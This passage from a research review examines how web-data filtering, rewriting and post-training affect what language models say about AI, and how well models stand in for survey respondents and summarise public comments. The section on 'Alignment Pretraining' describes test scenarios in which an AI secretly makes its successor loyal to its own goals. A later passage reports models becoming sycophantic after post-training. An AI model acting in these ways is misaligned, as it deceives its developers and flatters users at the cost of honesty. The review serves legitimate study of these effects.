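Published rewrites show some of the same losses. The tea reviewer wrote "I think" before explaining why the last sips were sweeter, but the explanation appears as fact in the encyclopedia version. Yu and Xiong's method was designed to be faithful, yet it changed the opening of a job candidate's answer to a programming question from "i THINK" to "Consider the binary representation". That page rose from the 4.8th percentile for quality to the 97.9th, though removing web clutter may also have helped. These examples don't show how often rewriting removes hedges, because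 researchers picked them as illustrations.

Other formats could remove more. A model asked to list the key facts in the worker's post might write that AI ordering systems get 20% of orders wrong, turning one person's guess about one diner into a general claim. FinePhrase's format for maths problems might produce a question about how many of 150 orders a chatbot gets right.

### Rescued opinions in a model's words

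The argument for rewriting is that keeping some of the worker's opinion is better than keeping none. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the filter kept about 10 of every 100 original pages. The corpus also included rewrites of 10 pages, about eight of which the filter had rejected, so it drew on roughly 18 pages instead of 10. A page's original score was only weakly correlated with its rewrite's score (0.18), which suggests that clumsy writers had almost as good a chance as fluent ones of having their rewritten pages kept. If clumsy writers' complaints about AI differ from those of fluent writers, rewriting should add claims that the corpus would otherwise lack.

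Whether a rewritten page still makes its author's claims depends on the rewriting method. Yu and Xiong used a language model to compare the key points of 30,000 pages with the rewritten versions. Their method preserved 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer points than the earlier methods, including Maini's and Nguyen's.

A rewriting model can also add material. Nguyen's team found that this was most likely when the original was short, had little information or covered unrelated topics. The model turned one page of gibberish, scattered with the phrase "insert excel into onenote", into a clear guide with three methods. That is harmless for a spam page, but a worker's short, vague complaint about AI might gain several paragraphs on the benefits and risks of automation, and those views would come from the model rather than the worker. Even Yu and Xiong's method added the word "renowned"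 to a description of a magazine's cover model.

The objection to rewriting is strongest if people want to know how the public talks about AI and how strongly it feels. GPT-3's filter reflected a language ideology that favoured edited prose, but it didn't change the wording of the pages it kept. A rewriting prompt applies the same preference to the wording itself. When Yu and Xiong tried using the DCLM classifier's score as the quality reward, their model learned to write in an academic tone, which the classifier scored highly.

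Rewriting also makes text more uniform. Nguyen's team compared equal amounts of several kinds of text and found that the original web pages had the largest number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The team's own rewrites came second, slightly ahead of the Wikipedia-style paraphrases and question-and-answer text from Nemotron-CC. Niklaus and colleagues found that how much the text repeats depends heavily on the model. Of 1,000 maths problems written by Qwen 3, 115 began with identical text, while the most common opening in a set written by SmolLM2 appeared three times. SmolLM2's more varied problems made better training data, although only 68% of them had complete solutions, so developers have a practical reason to preserve some variety.

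These tests measure words, openings and key points, but don't separate opinions from facts. Rewritten text could score well on all three and still express calmer views about AI than the original pages. FinePhrase and its source, FineWeb, are both public, so researchers could compare attitudes to AI in the two.

Rewritten text is unlikely to replace original pages completely, because models learn better from a mixture. In Niklaus's experiments, training on tutorials alone gave an average score of 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half of the text was original. The original pages mainly improved performance on tests of everyday language and common sense. But Niklaus's team took that half from pages with the highest educational scores, and Nguyen's team used the top 10% of their originals. The original wording that survives in both mixtures therefore comes mostly from people whose writing the classifier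 scored highly, and other people's writing appears only as a model's paraphrase.

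## Whether training text shapes what models say about AI

Filters change the mix of text a model learns from, but this can change the model's opinions only if the mix affects its answers. The most detailed evidence that it does comes from politics, where researchers have compared the opinions in training data with those of the resulting models. One team has run a stronger test for AI by training otherwise similar models on different amounts of text about it.

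### Political opinions in training data and in models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models with public training data. They took random samples of about 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each pretraining dataset and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the documents were labelled left- or right-leaning.

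The team then measured opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. If S documents support a policy and O documents oppose it, the dataset's stance is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

so 70 documents in favour and 30 against give a stance of 0.4. To get a comparable figure for the models, the team used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement to the models in 72 different ways, collected 30 answers each time, and averaged the results on the same scale from −1 to 1.

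| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.6 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 6.3 | 0.96 |
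| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 4.5 | 0.93 |

A base model's opinions must somehow come from its training text, since it has nothing else to learn them from. But the correlations don't show that a different mix of text would have led to different answers, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. They cover only eight issues, and the four pretraining datasets have very similar stances (an average correlation of 0.96 with each other), so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Olmo 3's data about as well as Falcon 2's own. Correlations also don't measure differences in overall level, so a model could be twice as far to the left as its data on every issue and still have a correlation of 1.

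All four datasets lean the same way on every issue, even though their developers filtered them differently and RefinedWeb's used no quality classifier. Ceron's team conclude that filtering has little effect on the direction of political opinion, though it may change its strength. RefinedWeb and The Pile differed significantly from Olmo 3's data on foreign and economic policy.

However, all four datasets had already been filtered, so comparing them can't show what the original crawl contained. AI could also differ from party politics. People on the left and the right both write editorials, blogs and comments, whereas experts and the public, whose opinions on AI differ, probably write in different formats. A filter that favours some formats could then shift the balance of opinion in the data more on AI than on migration.

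Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues in which extra training on partisan text shifted models' political positions. But partisan text is far more one-sided than filtered web text, so a quality filter would presumably have a smaller effect.

The most direct test would be to train matched models on differently filtered versions of the same crawl and compare their answers to opinion questions about AI. Penedo's and Wettig's teams have trained such models, but reported benchmark scores and perplexity, not opinions.

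### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model on text about treacherous AI makes it more likely to act treacherously. It compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of the DCLM dataset, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text in a late stage of pretraining called mid-training. The models differed mainly in how much text about AI their training data contained.

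The team trained one model on the unaltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discuss AI or portray evil non-human minds, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the remaining text. For the last two models, they kept the original text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either badly or well. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on.

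The team tested the models on 4,174 questions that offer an AI two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers or users want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team based the other 1,503 questions on textbooks and wrote no documents for them.

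| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50%, so neither the first model nor the one with extra stories of bad behaviour clearly preferred the misaligned action. The other two models' results were well away from chance. Text about AI therefore affects how a model answers when it speaks as an AI, and even 1% of the training text can have a large effect. A filter could still matter if it changes only the small part of a corpus that is about AI.

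However, that 1% was unusually concentrated. It contained about 2 million tokens for each of the 2,671 questions, and many of the documents explained why the AI had rejected the bad option. Ordinary web pages about AI are much more varied, and a quality filter only changes their proportions. Stories of bad behaviour also had no effect on the questions without matching documents. The team trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

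More importantly, these questions measure how a model would act as an AI rather than what it says about AI. A model could answer that it would accept being shut down and also that chatbots will take people's jobs. The restaurant worker's complaint is about an AI that gets orders wrong, not one that deceives its makers, and the experiment doesn't show how training on a million complaints like that would affect a model.

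### How much survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unchanged text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with stories of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. Most of the gap between the two remained, at 25 points compared with 36 before post-training.

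The model trained on the stories of bad behaviour made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but fewer than the unmodified model afterwards. Tice's team suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that has been trained on more examples of it. If something similar happens with opinions, a corpus with more hostile writing about AI won't necessarily produce a more hostile assistant.

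Timing also matters. The team trained another model with the stories of good behaviour added only in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many such stories throughout. Developers often save their most strictly filtered text for the end, as Su's team did with the last 6 trillion tokens of their longest run. The filters used for that text could therefore have more influence than its share of the total suggests.

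Commercial developers use much more elaborate post-training than this, including long reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of pretraining would survive such training. Most of the safety examples in their post-training concerned other problems, such as requests for dangerous information, so post-training aimed at the behaviour their questions tested might have erased more of the difference.

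### Post-training as the main rival explanation

Post-training can also give a model opinions that its pretraining text did not. The best-known evidence comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions they collected from Pew's American surveys.

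For a question with N answers in order, their measure of similarity is

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the smallest total distance that answers would have to move to turn one group's results into the other's. Pew's question about excitement and concern shows how it works. Among the public, 11% were more excited, 51% were more concerned and about 38% were in between. Among experts, the figures were 47%, 15% and about 38%. To match the experts, 36% of the public would have to move two steps, from concerned to excited, so W is 0.72. With three possible answers, the similarity is 0.64.

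Base models gave answers closer to those of lower-income and moderate Americans, while models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. So post-training seemed to change whose opinions a model resembled, possibly because the people who gave the feedback, or the companies that instructed them, preferred certain answers. These results are now historical, since the newest of the nine models dates from around the release of ChatGPT.

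Later research supports part of this account. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* summarises several studies in which post-trained models leaned further left than their base models. But Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same political direction as its later versions. Political documents made up a smaller share of its post-training data than of its pretraining data, but as a group they were more lopsided. In this case, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing lean rather than created one.

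How far models lean left is also uncertain. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that recent studies confirm the lean but find that earlier tests exaggerated it and that small changes to a question's format can shift the result. The paper also cites research in which training larger models to be truthful made them lean further left, even though truthfulness is not a political aim.

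A model's size may matter too. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the 38 statements from a popular German website for undecided voters. On a scale where 0% is the centre of the German parliament and 100% is its left edge, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and larger ones 22%. Meta trained the small and large versions of Llama 2 on the same text, so the text alone can't explain the difference between them. Exler and colleagues think the leftward lean probably comes from training data, but they don't reach a firm conclusion about its cause.

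Post-training can also make a model more likely to agree with the user. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tests a model with prompts that push it towards a particular answer. On questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, it gave the suggested answer 5.3% of the time as a base model and 57.7% of the time after training on example conversations. Such a model might praise or criticise AI depending on the user's own view.

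Sycophancy does not always begin in post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces it through several model families and finds that the timing varies. In Apertus it increased during post-training, and in K2-Horizon it was present from the first saved version. In Olmo 3 it appeared suddenly during mid-training, when the developers introduced text containing instructions. Developers now put some assistant-style text into pretraining, which blurs the boundary between pretraining and post-training.

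### Models and opinion in other countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) extended this kind of comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, a model from Anthropic gave answers most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told it to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved closer to those of people there, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably move the model's answers closer to those of people who speak it.

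Newer models still have some of these problems. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas, with users from ten countries, and compared 840 answers with results from the World Values Survey. On average, all three models gave more individualist advice than people's survey answers would suggest, with the largest gap for Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the models' advice was more traditional than the public's survey answers.

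These tests concern values in general, not AI. Studies of what models say about AI have found the opposite of what the same pattern would predict. North Americans are more nervous than excited about AI, so models that followed the pattern would tend to sound that way too.

### What models say about AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They began with 100 requests for advice, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" None mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists the models gave, usually in first place. The rate for individual models ranged from 57% to 86%. AI appeared in nearly every list of subjects to study or businesses to start, in 61% of career lists and in 41% of investment lists.

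No one knows how often AI ought to appear in these lists, so they don't prove that models are biased. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared models' pay estimates with US government records of jobs that employers wanted to fill with foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others of the same occupation, state, industry, year and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

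Next, the team swapped the titles within 495 pairs of jobs and kept the location, industry and other details the same. Giving a job the AI title instead of the non-AI title raised the models' salary estimate by 10.2% on average. Because only the title changed, this shows that the title caused the increase. According to the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

It is less clear whether the increase is a mistake. The official figure is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in a particular area, rather than the salary the employer offers. Matching jobs by occupation and pay level would make their prevailing wages similar even if companies paid a large premium for AI skills, so part of the 10% could reflect real salaries.

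A general enthusiasm for technology might also explain the result, so the last experiment compared AI with other computing subjects. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications American colleges had awarded, given each programme's subject, type of college and previous results. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar programmes in other computing subjects, and all 11 models erred in this direction. But about a third of the programmes had awarded no qualifications that year, and for these a guess of just three counts as a fourfold overestimate.

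All three experiments measure how important or lucrative a model rates AI to be, not how favorably it describes AI. Someone who expects AI to destroy many jobs could sensibly advise a student to learn about it. A model trained on thousands of complaints like the restaurant worker's could give the same advice, since the complaints also describe AI as spreading quickly.

Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, gave seven models 39 questions about attitudes toward artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The questions covered excitement, trust, jobs, privacy and the risk of AI dominance. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models scored between 3.32 and 4.12 and averaged 3.77. Three groups of people scored 2.75, 3.07 and 3.09.

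This is the closest anyone has come to giving models and people the same poll about advanced AI, but the comparison is weak. The 337 people came from two Serbian university networks, whose respondents were mostly young, and an international community of futurists, so they don't represent any country's public. The researchers tested the models around New Year 2024, and developers have long since replaced those systems. The poll also didn't ask about any other technology, so we can't tell whether the models favor AGI in particular or tend to give positive answers in general.

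The study's published scores don't show that commercial models favour AGI more than open ones. The three open models, from Meta and Mistral, averaged 3.86, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard averaged 3.74. In a later article about the study, *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, Bojić recalls a student's observation that the commercial models seemed more favourable. GPT-4 did have the highest score, and OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI. Bojić also says the study found no evidence of deliberate manipulation.

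The two studies show that the models tested tend to favour AI, at least in advice, estimates and answers about AGI. The public is much less favourable. Loakman and Lin found no area of life in which a majority of the public, or even of the practitioners they surveyed, expected AI to be beneficial overall.

### Possible sources of the favourable lean

Quality filtering could produce this lean by removing comments and other formats in which people wary of AI write. Even if it removed no criticism, it could have the same effect by changing the mix of topics in the training text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, nearly quadruples the share of text about science and technology. A model trained on many texts that describe AI as a growing field may suggest AI when asked for a promising field.

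But AI could be a frequent topic even in unfiltered text. Trabelsi and colleagues point to public discussion that links AI with growth and innovation. They also cite a paper under anonymous review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which reports that models recommend AI more often when asked for the "best" option or what is promising "now". All 100 of their own requests used such wording, so the 75% figure might be lower for more neutral questions. The effect of wording also suggests that some of the lean comes from an association between AI and novelty.

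The age of the text is another possible explanation, at least for the older models. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI.

Post-training is at least as plausible a cause. Trabelsi's team suggest that people who rate answers may prefer ones that sound ambitious or agreeable, and that developers' instructions often tell a model that it is an AI assistant. The team's instructions for the lists of recommendations didn't mention this, so the effect can occur without that reminder. The model could still have learned to favour AI during post-training.

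Bojić's results include a rough comparison of two models with the same pretraining. Perplexity, an AI search company, built PPLX-70B by further training Llama 2 70B. PPLX scored 3.55 on attitudes to AGI, while Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 3.96. Different post-training might explain the gap of 0.41. However, PPLX's total score also varied by 16 points over the three days of testing, or 0.41 points per question, so the gap could be chance.

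Finally, Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the lean may reinforce itself as text written by models is posted online and enters later training data. They did not test any of these explanations, and all 11 of their models had been through post-training, so their results can't show at which stage the preference began.

Researchers could separate the effects of filtering and post-training by training two base models on the same crawl, one with a quality filter and one without, and then post-training a copy of each. If the filtered base model were already more favourable to AI than the unfiltered one, filtering would be at least part of the cause. If both post-trained models favoured AI but neither base model did, post-training would be the better explanation. A third base model, trained on filtered text with the original mix of topics restored, could show whether the filter works by changing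 the mix of topics or by selecting certain writers within each topic.

Some of this could be tested without training new models, because Tice's team have released theirs. Asking those models Pew's questions would show whether removing most text about AI from the training data changes their answers about AI. The experiment could not isolate the effect of a quality filter, because all four models were trained on DCLM, whose classifier had already selected the pages.

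## Using models to estimate or summarise public opinion

Some researchers and companies already use language models to answer surveys in place of people. Others, including government agencies, use them to sort or summarise what people have written. Filtering is a bigger worry in the first case, because the model has to supply the opinions itself. In the second case, the model is given the opinions, and the worry is that it will miss some.

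### Synthetic respondents

A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers a survey as a particular person. The researcher writes a short description of the person, called a persona. It might describe a 34-year-old woman in Ohio who works in a diner, left school at 18 and votes Democrat. The model predicts how she would answer. A few thousand personas whose traits occur in the same proportions as in the population make up a "silicon sample". If a persona describes a real individual, often including their answers to other questions, researchers call it a digital twin.

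Surveys that use models in place of human respondents are attractive mainly because they save money and time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that a real survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a synthetic one takes minutes. Product teams, marketers and policy analysts already use synthetic surveys.

The idea of using language models to estimate public opinion dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed backstories of real American survey respondents. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) calls this the most influential early study. GPT-3's answers reproduced many of the overall patterns in the real surveys, so even after OpenAI's strict quality filtering, enough text remained for the model to learn how Americans' politics vary with their backgrounds.

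The best-known criticism came a year later in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024), which had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings toward social and political groups. The answers varied too little between personas, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the test. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, but later tests have found some of the same problems.

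### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic and two from Meta on ten questions about American attitudes and 16 about values in 63 countries. They compared the models with a simple lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics, such as age, sex and education. They prompted the models in two ways, asking either for the person's answer or for the probability of each possible answer.

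| | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' answers that the lookup table got right | 59% | 39% |
| Individuals' answers that the models got right | 50–59% | 17–25% |
| Distance from the public's overall results, one answer per persona | 0.06–0.09 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Distance from the public's overall results, probabilities | 0.01–0.02 | 0.04–0.05 |

(The distance runs from 0, for identical results, to 1. The last figure leaves out the smallest model, which mostly failed to give usable probabilities.)

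No model predicted individuals better than the table, and all did much worse than it on values. This is a demanding comparison, since the table needs real answers to the same question, and a company that had those would not need a synthetic survey. The last two rows are more encouraging, because the models came much closer to the public's overall results when they gave probabilities than when they answered as one person at a time. They seem to be better at estimating how opinion divides than at simulating individuals.

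When the models did play people, they exaggerated the influence of identity. Chen and colleagues measured this with the share of the variation in answers that a characteristic explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

People's political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. If two groups of equal size answered a yes-or-no question, 1.5% would mean that about 56% of one group and 44% of the other said yes, while 67% would mean about 91% and 9%. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. When the researchers used the models' answers to pick the group that held an attitude most strongly, they were wrong at least half the time. A government that used these models to find out which workers most fear losing their jobs to AI could make the same mistake.

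Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, explain why a synthetic survey can get averages roughly right and individuals wrong. They built digital twins of 14,000 Europeans, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the twins' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real people. Their analysis divides each answer into two parts:

answer = typical answer for people with that profile + individual difference

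The twins' answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the typical answer for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the person they represented. The profile explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers and, on the same scale, 62% in Gemini's and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Rerunning the same prompt didn't restore the missing differences, because the new answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile.

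Synthetic answers were also too consistent across questions. By one measure, people's answers varied along nearly ten dimensions and the models' along about five. This could be a serious problem for surveys about AI, because many people are both enthusiastic and worried, as Enock and Margetts found in Britain. A model that infers both answers from the same one or two facts about a persona might produce too few respondents who feel both.

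### Errors by group and country

The groups whose opinions models estimate least accurately vary with the place and the questions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins for Pew Research Center and found that the twins estimated the American public's mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), another part of the same report, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

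*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier research in Singapore in which synthetic answers were more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas. In Chile, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, 2025) found the closest match for people aged 45 to 59. It also reported accuracy above 90% on questions about trust, one of the best results so far.

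Differences between countries are hard to reproduce unless the persona names the country. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study, based on the same European survey, in which the median correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. A good average score can also hide failures for particular groups. *Missing the Margins*, a review of studies on how well models represent the population, found that 29% of them reached a positive conclusion, but 30% of those had not tested several demographic categories or the groups within them.

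Few tests of how well models estimate public opinion use questions about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, runs large international discussions called Global Dialogues. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes how to use the results to check how well models represent different demographic groups, and Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the benchmark consists of people's views on AI. This is the right kind of test, but we have to rely on surveys about other subjects for error rates.

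Those errors could distort a poll about AI. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Suppose "more concerned" is the most common answer in every group, and a model gives each persona the most common answer among people like them. The synthetic poll would correctly identify the majority view but put it at 100%. Real models are not that extreme, but the nearly universal answers in Pew's test are the same kind of error. This error would exaggerate concern about AI, while the models' own favourable lean would presumably reduce it, so it is hard to predict whether a synthetic poll would overstate or understate concern.

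### What a model can learn from polls

None of this shows that filtering is the cause, and there is a good argument that filtering matters little here. A model can learn that most Americans are concerned about AI from a few news reports about a Pew survey, without seeing thousands of complaints, and quality filters should tend to keep those reports. A model with web access can also look up polls published after its training. If the aim is to get the percentages right, losing what people wrote themselves may do very little harm.

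The evidence supports using models to estimate public opinion on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns's digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the twins were up to 12.8 points off, and more data and bigger models did not help. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) reviews a wider range of topics and concludes that models do well when people discuss an issue widely online. Morris and colleagues published their results through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. Still, we would expect this pattern if the models were mostly repeating published polls.

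Elections are a harder test because there is no result to copy yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares forecasts for 14 races this November. The synthetic surveys typically missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls. With only 14 races, some of that gap could be luck.

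Pew has asked the same question about AI for years, so a model should be able to estimate roughly how Americans answer it. But a model that repeated the 2023 figure for concern among adults under 30 would now be 13 points too low. Web search could correct that, but it couldn't help with a question no pollster has asked, such as whether a restaurant should have to consult its staff before installing a chatbot.

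Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. Recht sees nothing wrong with forecasting with a model, since nobody has to talk to voters to predict an election. The vote count later shows whether an election forecast was right, but no such count exists for how people feel about AI, so the only way to check a synthetic poll is to ask real people. The argument that models can learn from polls also depends on someone continuing to conduct them.

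### Reporting an opinion and voicing it

A model could estimate poll percentages correctly and still be a poor substitute for the people polled. To express a restaurant worker's opinion, it would also need the worker's reasons, wording and strength of feeling, which a poll result doesn't contain.

The best evidence on this comes from public comments on proposed US regulations. Before agencies make a rule, they publish a proposal and invite comments from anyone. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave 558 of these proposals to five models from OpenAI and Meta and asked for feedback. They used language models to split each comment into separate claims and to judge which of the five models' claims matched those in real comments.

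With the basic prompt, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made about the same proposal. The models' style was much more convincing. For most models, about two thirds to four fifths of the stylistic features matched ones in the real comments. The models were also less opposed to the proposals than real commenters and argued from different grounds:

| Share of claims that | Real comments | Models' comments |
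|---|---|---|
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Recommend changing it | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |

(The models' figures come mainly from GPT-5-mini.)

Part of the gap may be due to the task. Spangher and colleagues in effect asked how a proposal should change, which invites amendments more than outright opposition. When they then told the models to write as particular kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or an industry group, the models covered more of the points real people had made, mostly because they wrote several times as many claims. The share of the models' claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 percentage points.

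Giving GPT-5 evidence from real comments on other proposals raised the share of its claims that matched a real claim only slightly, from 18% to 25%. Real comments on the same proposal would help more, but nobody has those before a consultation opens.

The models also agreed with some groups more than others. When a model's claim and a real one made a point about the same thing, the researchers recorded whether the two took the same side:

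agreement = same side / (same side + opposite sides)

For most of the models, agreement was highest with government commenters and lowest with labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had agreement scores of 0.47 with government and 0.26 with unions. GPT-5 was more even, with 0.68 for industry and 0.61 for unions. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions relatively often, but less often than the models did. Three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'. If this pattern holds for rules about AI, a model's comments on a workplace chatbot rule would tend to cover compliance costs and reporting deadlines and leave out what it is like to work alongside a chatbot.

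Spangher and colleagues suspect that pretraining is responsible, and that technical and legal text influences how a model writes about regulation so strongly that a simple instruction to write as someone else can't overcome it. If so, filters that favour this kind of text would make the problem worse. But they didn't test the idea, and all the models had been through post-training, which could also produce caution. When a model addressed a real commenter's point, it argued both sides 18% of the time. Suchecki and Florès cite research in which training on human feedback made a model's output less varied, but they stress that this doesn't prove such training caused the lack of variety in their own results.

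Suchecki and Florès cite a 2025 paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, which found that language models misrepresent and flatten identity groups. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Both can be true if a model portrays the members of each group as too similar to each other and too different from everyone else. Filtering could contribute to this. If a filter keeps articles about restaurant workers but drops most of what the workers write, the remaining text is more useful for describing a typical worker than for imitating a particular one. Researchers could test this by training matched models on filtered and unfiltered text, giving them the same personas and comparing how much their answers vary.

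### Consultations

A model that summarises submitted comments can work from opinions people have already expressed. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. This analysis can affect the law because agencies sometimes adopt commenters' wording. They did so directly for 11% of the related comments when they changed part of a proposal, and for 26% when they added new provisions. A tool that replaced a commenter's words with a bland summary could therefore reduce that person's influence even if it recorded their position correctly.

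Even a perfect summary of consultation responses would describe only the people and organisations that chose to respond, who are not a cross-section of the public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines government requests for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals sent 161 of the roughly 450 responses (36%), fewer than firms (106) and think tanks, universities and other research groups (66) combined. The mix differed considerably between the countries, partly because the governments publicised their requests in different ways.

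Officials can read every response to a consultation that receives a few hundred. But in 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, received about 25 million comments in a consultation on its rules for internet providers. Many came from campaigns that gave supporters a template to submit. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments with MinHash, the method developers use to deduplicate training text, and extracted claims only from representative comments in each group. This makes the workload manageable but can lose what individuals added to the template.

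Counting 400 copies of a petition as one comment is defensible in a US rulemaking, because a rulemaking is not a vote. The law lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments" and requires agencies to answer the significant ones. But the legal scholar Nina Mendelson has argued that agencies should take large numbers of individual comments seriously as expressions of what citizens want. An agency can satisfy both views more easily than an AI developer can, because it still has every original comment and can publish the number of distinct arguments alongside the number of people who made each one.

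AI tools can do much of this sorting well. In the FCC case, Spangher's software found 88% of the about 1,200 links an earlier researcher had identified between the regulator's responses and the comments they answered. The team also had people check 50 labels from each of eleven steps in the process, and 95% were correct. Results varied more at an intermediate step, where a small model matched texts. Its F1 scores were 0.73 to 0.81 at four agencies, but below 0.1 at six others where it had very few examples to learn from. The lack of examples also makes those low scores uncertain, but they show why an agency should test a tool on its own comments.

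Software can also lose comments before analysing them. Only about 71% of the comments in the collection produced usable text, because some records were unavailable and some files were unreadable. The figure was 43% for NIST, the US standards agency, whose work includes AI.

It is less clear whether short or informal comments do worse. Peng and Yang cite a study in which language models sorted answers to an open question about the most important issue facing the country almost as accurately as humans did. Such answers are usually brief, so shortness alone need not be a problem. But Peng and Yang also report that models are less reliable on text that is subjective, contested or emotionally charged, as many complaints about AI are.

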